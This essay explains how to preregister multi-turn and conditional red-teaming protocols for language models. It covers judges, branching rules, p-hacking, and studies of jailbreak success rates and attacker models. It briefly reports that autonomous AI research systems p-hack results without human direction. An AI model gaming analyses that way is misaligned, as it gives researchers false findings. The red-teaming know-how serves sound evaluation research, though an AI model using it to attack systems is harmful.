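# Pre-registering multi-turn and conditional protocols for red-teaming language models

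## Red-teaming over several turns, and what it means to register a study in advance

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. To red-team a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people or other programs deliberately try to make it misbehave, so that its developers learn of weaknesses before somebody exploits them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

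*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using teams of mock attackers to check the security of classified systems. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice lost something when it moved to AI, because red teams used to attack a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas many AI companies attack a model they have already built. They may well be right, but the measurement problem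 arises in this narrower activity, because it is the one that yields success rates.

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, whereas a red team can fit its attack to the particular system it is testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count this as a key advantage of red-teaming in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they also report doubts about whether the method gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they may try and what tools the model can use. Failing to find flaws also doesn't show that the system has few of them.

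### What happens in a conversation

The target model is the model under test. A probe is a message the tester sends to it, and a turn is a probe and its reply. A scenario is a test case, with its goal and opening message.

In a harmless example, a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to take. The tester wants to know whether the target model will, at any point in the conversation, name a dose without first asking what other medicines the user takes. The model first declines and recommends a pharmacist. The user then rephrases the request, saying that the pharmacy is closed and a rough idea would do.

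The model's reply to that second message also depends on the first turn. A chat model ordinarily keeps no memory between turns, so each time a message arrives, the surrounding software passes it the conversation history, meaning all the probes and replies so far, and the model writes a continuation. The input for the second turn therefore includes the refusal from the first. The model might have answered differently if the user had opened with "the pharmacy is closed".

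It might also have been different by chance. A language model writes its text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that, for each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its weight becomes *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, and the software rescales all the weights so that they again add up to one.

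Suppose the next word can be only one of three, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely word is chosen more often. At temperature 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which makes the least likely word nearly twice as likely as before. If one of those words begins a refusal and another begins an answer, which one the user gets can depend on the random draw.

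Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the same input often gives different outputs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated tests in which models carry out tasks over many steps, and the scores varied under identical settings, even at temperature zero. They varied enough that a gain of three percentage points on a single run could be chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness that designers add deliberately, through settings like temperature, from the randomness that comes from the underlying computing system. Turning the temperature down removes only the deliberate part. The remaining randomness matters more over several turns, because a small difference in the first reply becomes part of the history for every later reply.

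The study also needs a judge, a person or program that classifies each reply. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, list the usual choices: a keyword search, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, another language model, or a human reader. Keyword lists are easy to control but ignore meaning. A list that treats "I can't" as a refusal would misclassify "I can't see a problem, take two". Language models handle that sentence correctly, but they have their own biases, and their verdicts can change when the provider updates the model. *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated system for red-teaming over several turns, uses three judges and a five-point scale so that disagreement between judges and partial compliance stay visible.

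In the medication test, if the tester plans to rephrase only after a refusal, the judge must decide during the conversation whether the reply was a refusal. A mistake at that stage does more damage than a mistake in the final scoring. A second judge can later correct a wrong final label from the transcript, but a mistake during the conversation leads the tester to send the wrong probe, so the transcript doesn't contain the conversation that the test was meant to produce.

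### Scripts, rules and improvisation

Much safety testing avoids these complications by stopping after one turn. The tester sends a list of prompts and classifies each response as harmful or not. This suits an application that ignores earlier messages. But Purpura and colleagues point out that some failures appear only after several turns, and single-turn tests miss these in a chatbot that uses earlier messages. A tester can look for such failures in three ways.

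The simplest protocol is a fixed script. The tester writes, say, three messages about the painkiller and sends them in order, regardless of the model's replies. Every target model gets the same probes, and anyone can list them in advance or run them again. But the script can't adapt to the replies. If the second message was written to answer a refusal, the tester sends it even when the model has just named a dose, and the conversation no longer resembles one a real user would have.

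In a conditional protocol, the tester still writes every branch in advance, but the target model's replies determine which branch a conversation takes. In the medication scenario, the tester might send the rephrased question if the model refuses, supply a prepared list if it asks about other medicines, and stop if it names a dose.

Another approach is free improvisation, where a person reads each reply and sends whatever seems promising. This comes closest to what a determined adversary does, and people are good at it. Purpura and colleagues cite work in which human panels found multi-turn failures well beyond the reach of the automated methods tested alongside them. A language model can also improvise. Usually, an attacking model writes a probe, the target replies, an evaluating model grades the exchange, and the attacking model uses the grade to adapt its next attempt.

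Improvisation is excellent for showing that a failure is possible, since one transcript is enough, but much worse for showing how often it happens, because the test changes from one conversation to the next. If few attacks succeed, the target may be robust or the tester may be tired. Attacking models can also be inconsistent. During the development of *ADVERSA*, some drifted away from their assigned objective as the conversation went on. Others declined to write the attack, which used up a turn without sending the target model anything and made the target look more resistant than it was. Fixing the attacking model's version and instructions helps make the test repeatable, but readers still can't tell from the instructions what the model will send.

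### Committing to a plan before the data exist

Preregistration is a time-stamped public commitment to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the researchers collect data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features: before observing the outcomes, researchers specify the design and analysis and post the plan in a repository where others can find it, and afterwards they report every analysis they planned. The reporting requirement is easy to overlook, but without it researchers could plan ten analyses and publish only the two with favorable results.

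Medicine adopted registration before the social sciences did. A drug trial may measure survival, pain, hospital stays and a dozen other things, and a team that picks its main outcome after looking at the data can usually find one that favours the drug. Registration lets readers see that the outcome was switched. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychology took up registration during the replication crisis, when many published findings did not hold up as other teams repeated the studies. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported 100 such replications in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, since it can miss a real effect, but the average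 effect also shrank by half, from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197, which bad luck in a few replications would not explain.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) had already published part of the explanation in *False-Positive Psychology*. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if data at least that extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time when there is no effect. The paper showed that false positives can be much more common than that. Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and reported, with a significant test, that the Beatles song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger. The data were real, but the impossible result came from what they named researcher degrees of freedom, the many defensible choices, such as when to stop collecting data or which measures and comparisons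 to use, that a researcher can adjust until a significant result appears.

Simmons and colleagues also simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, or average them, got a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Adding more observations when the first test wasn't significant gave a rate of 7.7%. Choosing whether to adjust for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four kinds of choice gave 60.7%. None of this requires dishonesty, because each choice looks reasonable when the researcher makes it. In 2011 they mainly proposed fuller disclosure, but by the time of *False-Positive Citations* (2018) they were emphasizing preregistered analyses.

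Tests of language models offer at least as many choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists several, including the model version, the wording of prompts, the temperature, the number of retries and the treatment of refusals. One such choice mattered in *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study of the harm that models do by omitting clinical information, which is close to the medication scenario. The paper lists its departures from the registered plan, which called for average scores per scenario and excluded empty replies. The reported analysis instead used scores for individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score of 4. Under the registered analysis, the main test is significant for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Either treatment of empty replies is defensible, since an empty reply leaves a patient with nothing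 but could also be a technical fault. Because the plan was on record, readers can see that the choice affects the result for one model.

A registered plan also separates confirmatory from exploratory analysis. Confirmatory analysis follows a plan fixed before the researchers saw the data, and the usual error rates apply to it. Exploratory analysis is whatever they decide on afterwards. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call the two prediction and postdiction. They write that preregistration keeps people from mistaking postdiction for prediction, and they insist that it does not rank one above the other. Most red-teaming is exploratory and ought to be, because researchers cannot register a hypothesis about a weakness they have not thought of.

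*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) clearly separates confirmatory from exploratory work. The researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered it, along with a rule for which future models would count. The first eligible release, Grok 4.20, supplied the confirmatory result. Nobody could have tuned the registered protocol to Grok 4.20's answers, since the model was not yet out. The study labels its follow-up analyses of five later models exploratory.

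Red-teaming over several turns fits this pattern less neatly. Under Vaccaro's template, testers register the complete wording of every prompt before data collection begins. This is easy with a fixed script, but with a conditional protocol the tester does not know at registration which second message the painkiller conversation will need, because that depends on the first reply. By the fourth or fifth turn, there are far too many possible histories to write out.

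The tester can still register the rule that picks the message. Nosek and colleagues suggest a similar approach for statistical tests, which is to register a decision tree where the right test depends on how the data turn out. Vaccaro's template also accepts staged designs if the researchers state the "if this, then that" beforehand. Nosek and colleagues warn that a tree can have bias built into it, for instance an instruction to try one exclusion rule after another until the result is significant. Such a rule makes the inference invalid even when it is publicly registered. A red-team rule needs even more care than a rule for choosing a statistical test, where the data have already been collected and only the analysis depends on the rule. In the medication test, "rephrase if the judge labels the reply a refusal" determines which conversations happen.

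## The case for registering red-team studies, and the objections

The case for registering a red-team study in advance rests on four claims:

1. Choices that a researcher doesn't disclose can produce almost any result.
2. With language models, trying out those choices is cheap, and the search leaves no trace in the published paper.
3. A conditional protocol adds more choices at every turn.
4. A time-stamped rule exposes the search.

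All four are plausible, but "almost any result" goes too far, and a time stamp exposes less than one might hope.

### What undisclosed choices can do

Simmons and colleagues simulated the liberties researchers take in experiments on people. Vaccaro catalogues 31 such liberties in experiments on AI models, from the choice of model to the write-up. Some are familiar from psychology, such as dropping outliers after seeing the results. Others are possible because the subject is a program. A researcher can switch model versions after a disappointing first run, allow longer answers in one condition than in another, turn conversation memory on or off, or resend the question whenever the model refuses.

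To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. For example, people who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tend to guess a greater length than people who are first asked whether it is longer than 500. Vaccaro crossed nine models with three system prompts (instructions given to a model before the conversation), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This produced 2,430 specifications, each a defensible way to run the study.

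For each specification, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore choose a specification and report that language models share the human bias, that they lack it, or that they have the opposite one. The researcher could also pick three models from different families that happen to agree, and present the agreement as a robustness check.

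Nobody in this study was trying to make a model misbehave, so the spread in anchoring scores doesn't measure how far a red-team success rate would move. The range also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates will lie far apart even if the specifications make no difference, and because some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others. But a red-teamer makes the same kinds of choices, such as picking a model version, wording the opening message and deciding what to do with refusals.

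Red-teaming studies provide direct evidence that one of these choices, the judge, can change the results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight methods of getting past the safeguards of three models by their attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a method succeeded. One method ranked first, at 96.0%, when the judge was a list of refusal phrases, and last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that graded the content. On one target model, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only restated the request, so they were harmless but contained no refusal phrase. The judge's settings matter too. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), raising the judging model's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the reported success rate by up to 54 percentage points.

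Wording can have a similar effect. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites work in which models' moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Lin lists unregistered researcher degrees of freedom among the common ways such studies fail.

Still, researchers can't get any result they want. In Simmons and colleagues' simulation, even a researcher who combined all four kinds of choice found no significant effect about 39% of the time. But undisclosed choices can often move a result to the side the researcher prefers, and the rest of the argument requires only this weaker claim.

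### Cheap searches and branching rules

Vaccaro's explanation of why AI experiments are especially exposed is that they combine two things that are usually separate. Experiments on people leave the researcher plenty of freedom, but every extra condition means recruiting and paying more volunteers. Running a standard benchmark again costs little, but its questions and scoring are fixed. In an experiment on a language model, the researcher designs the questions and the scoring, and another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. The published paper may describe one model and one prompt without mentioning the other models or the dozens of earlier drafts. The search doesn't even need a person. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites findings that autonomous AI research systems frequently do it without human direction. (P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until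 it gives a significant result.)

This argument applies fully to automated red-teaming but less to panels of human testers. Human testers cost money and get tired, so nobody repeats a large human exercise thirty times without disclosing it. A ten-turn conversation costs more than a single question, but still much less than a human tester.

A conditional protocol adds further choices, which multiply with each gate. A gate is a point in the conversation where the judge classifies a reply and the class determines the next probe. Suppose the judge uses three classes and the tester has drafted two possible probes for each class. One gate then allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules, and three gates, each with its own rule, allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If the rule can also depend on how the judge classified earlier replies, the tester has to choose between two probes in 3 situations at the first gate, 9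 at the second and 27 at the third. That makes 39 situations and 2³⁹ possible rules, about 550 billion.

The number of possible rules overstates the danger, because most of them differ only in branches that few conversations reach and would give nearly the same success rate, and nobody is going to try billions of them. The more realistic danger is that a tester makes a handful of edits after reading some transcripts. In the painkiller test, suppose the target model replies that the dose depends on body weight and that most adults follow the packet. The judge could label this a refusal, a request for information or an answer, and each label leads to a different probe. A tester who notices that more conversations end in failure when such replies count as refusals may adopt that reading and sincerely believe it is the sensible one.

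If the tester has registered the rule, readers can find any later edit by comparing the registered and published versions. A match shows only that the rule existed before the reported conversations, not how many other rules the tester tried before registering it.

### An earlier debate in language technology

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) had already argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP) in *Preregistering NLP research*. They searched the field's main archive for "preregister" and "preregistration", found four papers, and thought the field was wrong to neglect the practice. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before starting a study. Before an error analysis, for example, researchers would state what kinds of error they expect, how they will sample the outputs and how many people will judge them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favoured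 registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. They admitted that researchers can't foresee every outcome, that a dishonest one could "preregister" a finished study, and that some kinds of study may not suit the format.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue between Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart imagines Hippocrates with ten brain-injured soldiers and two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of rational thought. Hippocrates looks at the soldiers, sees support only for the brain hypothesis, and registers that one, so the hypothesis he registers isn't a real prediction. Zeny suggests registering before collecting any data. Socart replies that most NLP studies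 reuse existing datasets, so this would allow only one registered study per dataset.

Red-teaming avoids half of this problem because every run produces new conversations. The other half is worse than in Hippocrates' case, because the target model remains available and the tester can rehearse on it until the outcome of the registered run is almost certain.

Søgaard and colleagues take a middle position, requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as legal or medical decision support. Elsewhere in NLP, they argue, other researchers can quickly rerun the work and correct it. By that standard, preregistration ought to be required for a study whose attack success rate helps a developer decide whether to release a model. A drug trial mainly has to guard against finding a benefit that isn't there, but the serious mistake in red-teaming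 may be different. Registration constrains both developers testing their own models, who may be tempted towards a success rate that is too low, and researchers presenting new attacks, who may be tempted towards one that is too high.

### If anyone can rerun the test

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) used GPT-3 in place of human subjects in economics experiments and doubted that preregistration would work for such experiments. Horton thought registries work because each experiment has a fixed cost, and that their benefit is hard to see "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Horton preferred experiments that anyone can easily copy and rerun.

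Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense used to limit how much a researcher could search. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, the pooling of published studies, which costs next to nothing. Researchers still widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, because authors have so much freedom over which studies to include. This is a good answer to the claim that registration is unnecessary, but it doesn't quite answer Horton's point about incentives. A cheat who wants to know the result before registering has to pay for the experiment twice, which is a deterrent if it costs a million dollars but not if it costs one. The objection from low cost is therefore a version of the worry about Hippocrates.

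In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning no longer make this argument in the conclusion, and they acknowledge that researchers may try many prompts and report only the favourable results. As remedies, they propose publishing all the code and showing results under many variants of the prompt. They tested such variants themselves, using a question about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They ran it in ten languages, in ten alternative versions, and in ten more that GPT-4 had written specifically to make respondents answer differently.

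Vaccaro thinks open code solves a different problem from pre-registration. It lets another team get the same numbers from the same procedure, but it doesn't show the prompts, models and settings that the researcher tried and abandoned. A configuration selected because it gave the desired answer will probably give that answer again. Open code also leaves reviewers to look for this selection, although they have little time and would have to pay for the extra runs, while the original researcher already knows the history. Testing many variants helps more, and Horton and colleagues' deliberately hostile versions are a stricter check than most studies attempt. But if the researcher chooses the variants after seeing results, that choice is another undisclosed way to influence the findings.

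Another fair objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. A success rate for one wording, one judge and one branching rule may not hold for others, and registering the specification doesn't make it more representative. Vaccaro accepts this as a real limitation. Researchers can partly address it by registering several specifications and a rule for combining their results, such as taking the average or the worst case, and then reporting every result. For example, a red team could register four branching rules and commit to publishing all four success rates. Registration doesn't require significance tests either, since researchers can instead commit in advance to estimating a rate and its margin of error.

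### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

None of these replies stops a tester from exploring first and registering afterwards. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. This helps when researchers are honest and forces dishonest ones to lie on the record, but readers still have to take the researcher's word for it.

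*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering a test to run on a model that has not come out yet, so researchers may explore existing models as much as they like beforehand.

The researchers tested the idea on questions where any positive finding would be false. One task used 100 peer reviews of scientific papers from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write them. The researchers asked models to label each review as written by a human or by AI, and assumed that the true share of AI reviews was zero. The other task used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and the models had to say which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should be lower about half the time. The researchers wrote 11 configurations that someone looking for an effect might try. Some contained leading hints or worked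 examples, some raised the temperature to 2, and some presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

They ran all this on the 14 existing models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and after registering the procedure on six later ones. For each hack that worked on one model, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model to be released:

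| | Hacks that worked on a model | Failed on the next model | Share stopped (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |
| Registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The first two rows pool models from before and after the registration. The last row is the confirmatory result, for which the next model was Grok 4.20. Its seven hacks come from GPT-5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and was missing from the registration's list of pilot models. This didn't make the result look better, because starting from the previous model, GPT-5.3, would have given five hacks, and all five would have failed on Grok 4.20.

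The protection comes from having to name the configuration beforehand. Waiting for a newer model would not have given the same protection, because 5 of the 22 combinations of task and configuration produced a false effect on Grok 4.20 itself. A researcher free to search them would have found one quickly.

The researchers also tried to beat their own protocol. If a cheater registers the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often so far, the protocol still stops at least 60% of hacks. If the cheater accepts only one company's models, it stops at least half, though that figure is based on small numbers. To check whether the protocol also suppressed real effects, they resampled the diaries to create genuine differences of known size. These differences replicated on the next model about as often as in a second run on the same model. The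 delay was modest, with a median wait of 10.3 days for the next eligible release.

The weak point is that about a quarter of the hacks survived, far more than the 5% that people expect from a significance test. The diary results are also hard to interpret because the threshold was so low. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, so many of the 44 "hacks" may have been lucky results that did not recur on the next model. According to the paper, a conventional test would require 59%, which only two of the diary results reached. The peer reviews are better evidence, but they included only 23 hacks. Both tasks ask for one of two labels, and neither involves a conversation. Someone could also cheat by registering many configurations privately and revealing only the one that worked, although some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every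 entry public.

Red teams would face two further difficulties. First, an attack that works on one model may fail on its successor because the successor is safer. In these tasks the true answer was known, so a result that vanished on the next model had to be an artefact. Second, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that model, not the next one. The design suits general claims, such as that one branching rule finds more failures than another, or that failures become more common in later turns. For a release decision, a tester could get some of the same protection by registering the rule before getting access to the finished model.

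### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Critics also worry that registration will stifle discovery, since many interesting findings about language models came from people exploring without a hypothesis. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploration, and that a surprise becomes more credible when a registered follow-up confirms it. The rules do allow this, but the incentives may still discourage exploration. As Socart points out in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, if registration becomes a badge of honour, supervisors will steer their students towards studies that can earn it. Zeny says this bias would be welcome, but in red-teaming it wouldn't be, because somebody has to find a weakness before anyone can measure it.

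Red-teamers don't need registration to show that a failure exists. One transcript is enough, regardless of how many attempts came before it or what the tester had planned. Registration matters when someone uses the transcript to claim how often the failure occurs. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes. A claim like "This model names a dose in 30% of conversations" depends on which conversations the tester counted, how many attempts each scenario got and when the tester stopped. Registration fixes those choices in advance.

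People who do security work may raise a different objection, that real adversaries follow no protocol. They improvise, share tricks and keep going after a fixed rule would have stopped, so a success rate under a registered rule may have little to do with what happens after release. This is right, and it means the success rate can't be used to show that a model resists every attack. No finite test can show that, registered or not. The same logic appears in Søgaard and colleagues, where Socart explains that the claim that a technique improves a language system needs only one setting in which it holds, while the claim that it doesn't has to hold in all of them.

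A registered rate is still useful for comparisons. A developer who changes a model's training may want to know whether it now gives fewer unsafe answers about medicines. If a tester improvises differently against each version, any difference in the results could come from the model or from the testing. Applying the same rule to both versions avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of attack the rule contains. If the rate falls from 30% to 2%, the new training has probably helped against those attacks, but a determined person with a different approach may still succeed quickly.

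## The branching protocol as a rule written in advance

A conditional protocol is a function from conversation histories to actions. After turn *t*, the history is

*h*ₜ = (*p*₁, *r*₁, *p*₂, *r*₂, …, *p*ₜ, *r*ₜ),

where each *p* is a probe and each *r* is the target model's reply. For any such history, the function gives one of four actions: send a particular probe, retry, restart or stop. To retry means asking the target model for its last reply again and discarding the one it gave. To restart means opening a fresh conversation in the same scenario, with nothing in the history.

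Nobody can list every reply a model might write, so the tester defines a few response classes, and at each gate a judge sorts the reply into one of them. The probe bank holds the messages the tester may send. A retry rule gives the reasons for asking again and the number of attempts allowed. A stopping rule gives the classes that end a conversation, and the horizon is the maximum number of turns. If the tester chooses between two probes at random, the function gives a probability for each one instead of a single action.

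When the testing software retries a turn, the discarded reply does not appear in the history that the target model sees, so the software has to count retries separately. Otherwise the rule "retry if the reply is empty" would run forever against a model that keeps returning nothing.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran a protocol of this kind on 17 chatbots. They tested how long a chatbot keeps recommending outside help, such as a crisis line, when a simulated user discloses suicidal thoughts and repeatedly declines that help. The probe bank held 15 opening messages, ten messages declining help and a series of lines about medieval history. After every reply, a judge decided whether the chatbot had recommended any person or service outside the conversation. If it had, the user sent the next message declining help. The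 user switched to the medieval history lines at the first reply without a recommendation, or after the tenth decline. Each opening message started ten conversations with each chatbot, 2,550 in all. The average number of declines a chatbot withstood ranged from 0.01 to 9.94.

That top figure depends on the horizon. In 698 conversations, or 27%, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth decline, and nobody knows how long it would have continued. The first pilot round used a horizon of five, which would have hidden even more. Nepal and colleagues extended it to ten and wrote all the user's messages before collecting their data. But they registered no protocol, so readers have to rely on the paper's account of the order of events.

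### Trees and state machines

A small protocol is easy to draw as a tree. The opening message is the trunk, and each response class is a branch leading to another probe. Two conversations are at the same point in the tree only if the judge has assigned their replies the same classes in the same order.

Trees grow quickly. With three response classes and no early stop, the tester needs one probe for the first turn, three for the second and nine for the third. For *T* turns, the number of positions that need a probe is

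1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3^(*T*−1) = (3^*T* − 1)/2,

which is 13 for three turns, 121 for five and 29,524 for ten. Several positions can share the same wording, but the tester still has to decide what to send at each one. Early stopping helps a lot. If one of the three classes always ends the conversation, the total falls to 2^*T* − 1, or 31 probes for five turns.

When researchers sample every branch, the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In the short test in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), every message had two continuations, down to a depth of 11 messages, which makes 2,048 paths per tree. At the long test's depth of 101 messages, a complete tree would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths. For that test, the researchers instead ran 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and opening prompt.

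The protocol can also be written as a state machine, a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each response class. Conversations that reach the same state by different routes then get the same probe. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a harmless example, a self-help chatbot with 12 states, in which the state machine directs the chatbot's side of the conversation instead of a tester's. A classifier labels the user's mood as positive or negative. The chatbot immediately asks users in a positive mood whether they want an exercise, but first talks with the others about what happened.

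If every state records the whole path so far, the state machine and the tree are the same protocol. They differ when paths merge into one state, because only the tree can still give those conversations different probes. A state machine can also express a loop such as "rephrase after every refusal" as a single state with an arrow back to itself, while the equivalent tree never ends unless the protocol limits the number of turns. Some states also need a counter, because the label on the latest message doesn't always determine the next step. The self-help chatbot, for example, must receive at least two messages about the user's emotions before it moves on.

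Merging paths, or pooling, is the standard way to limit growth in the number of probes. If the next probe depends only on the turn number and which of three classes the latest reply falls into, the tester needs 1 + 3(*T* − 1) probes. That is 13 instead of 121 for five turns, and 28 instead of 29,524 for ten.

Pooling has drawbacks, though. In the painkiller test, one model might refuse and then give a partial answer, while another gives two partial answers. The pooled rule gives both conversations the same third probe, but each model responds to it with a different history in context. The probe also has to make sense after either history, which rules out wording such as "you said earlier that you couldn't help". And a failure rate for the pooled state is an average over the routes that lead there. Suppose 60% of conversations fail after a refusal and a partial answer, and 20% fail after two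 partial answers. A model whose conversations take each route equally often has a failure rate of 40%, while one that behaves identically on each route but takes the first 80% of the time has a rate of 52%. The tester can limit this problem by recording the full path even where the rule ignores it, so that an analyst can separate the routes later.

Even a small tree can leave some branches with very few conversations. Imagine a team with 300 medication scenarios like the one about the painkiller, each of which it runs once. The judge labels a reply unsafe if it names a dose without first asking about other medicines, partial if it gives some guidance on dosing but no figure, and safe otherwise. After the opening message, the conversations divide like this:

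| First reply | Conversations | Next step | Margin of error for a rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 60 | Stop | – |
| Partial | 30 | Probe C | ±18 points |
| Safe | 105 | Probe A, chosen at random | ±10 points |
| Safe | 105 | Probe B, chosen at random | ±10 points |

The margins are at the 95% level. For the partial branch, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18, so if 15 of those 30 conversations end in failure, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 96 partial replies, and since only one scenario in ten produces one, about 960 scenarios. At the next gate the 30 conversations divide among three classes again, so at least one class will contain ten or fewer. The team can estimate all this before registering if a pilot run gives it rough class frequencies. A separate problem is that the 240 surviving conversations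 don't represent the full set of scenarios, because the first gate has already removed those that failed immediately.

### Replies that the tester didn't expect

A branching rule is complete if a stranger could apply it to any reply from the model without asking the tester what to do. Most draft rules probably fail this test because people write branches only for the replies they expect.

Some replies fit two classes. A chatbot might say that it can't give medical advice, name a dose anyway and then ask about other medicines. An order of precedence settles this by classing a reply that names a dose before the question as unsafe, whatever else it contains. Nepal and colleagues avoided the conflict by asking the judge three separate yes-or-no questions and basing nearly all the branching on one of them, about recommending help. A tester can also write definitions that exclude one another. *LLMs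 Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) sorts replies into seven types, including a refusal, a hedge, a clarifying question and a blank. A clarifying question must be a single specific question in under 100 words, so longer or vaguer replies belong to other types. But its definition of a refusal excludes replies with a follow-up question, and its definition of a general discussion excludes refusals. Taken literally, these definitions seem to leave no place for a common reply such as "I can't help with that. What else can I do for you?"

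Half-refusals are harder, because precise definitions don't remove the ambiguity. The five-point scale in *ADVERSA* separates a hard refusal, with no relevant content, from a soft one that declines but acknowledges the topic or offers alternatives. The three judges disagreed mostly at this boundary. They scored one reply 1, 2 and 1, and both readings were defensible. Taking the median settles the score but doesn't make the distinction more reliable. A gate that sends different probes after hard and soft refusals relies on the distinction that judges make least consistently. The same probe should follow both unless the tester has a strong reason to separate them.

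Empty replies affected the results of Nepal and colleagues, even though they had been more careful than most. They told the judge to answer yes when it was unsure whether a reply recommended help. If the judge failed three times to return a valid answer, the software would also assume a yes, so that an error could never end the series of declines early. The judge never failed three times, but 21 series ended early on replies with no text. The judge classified these blank replies as not recommending help, so the user changed the subject. Twelve of these conversations were with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and leaving them out raises its average from 9.33 declines to 9.75.

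Across the whole study, 407 replies were empty, and 363 of those had reached the 5,000-token limit. The limit includes the hidden reasoning that some models write before their visible answer, so a model could reach it before answering. The registered rule should therefore state the token limit and what to do when a model reaches it. For the painkiller test, a sensible rule would be to retry an empty or cut-off reply twice, then stop and record the conversation as incomplete.

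Service errors need a separate class from refusals. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, gave four models 100 attempts each at breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server. During the runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the provider's overloaded service returned 91 error messages. The software handled them like refusals, which cut 39 runs short. An earlier draft of the paper reported a refusal rate of 42%, but Erdem later checked the full logs and found that none of the 91 messages was a refusal.

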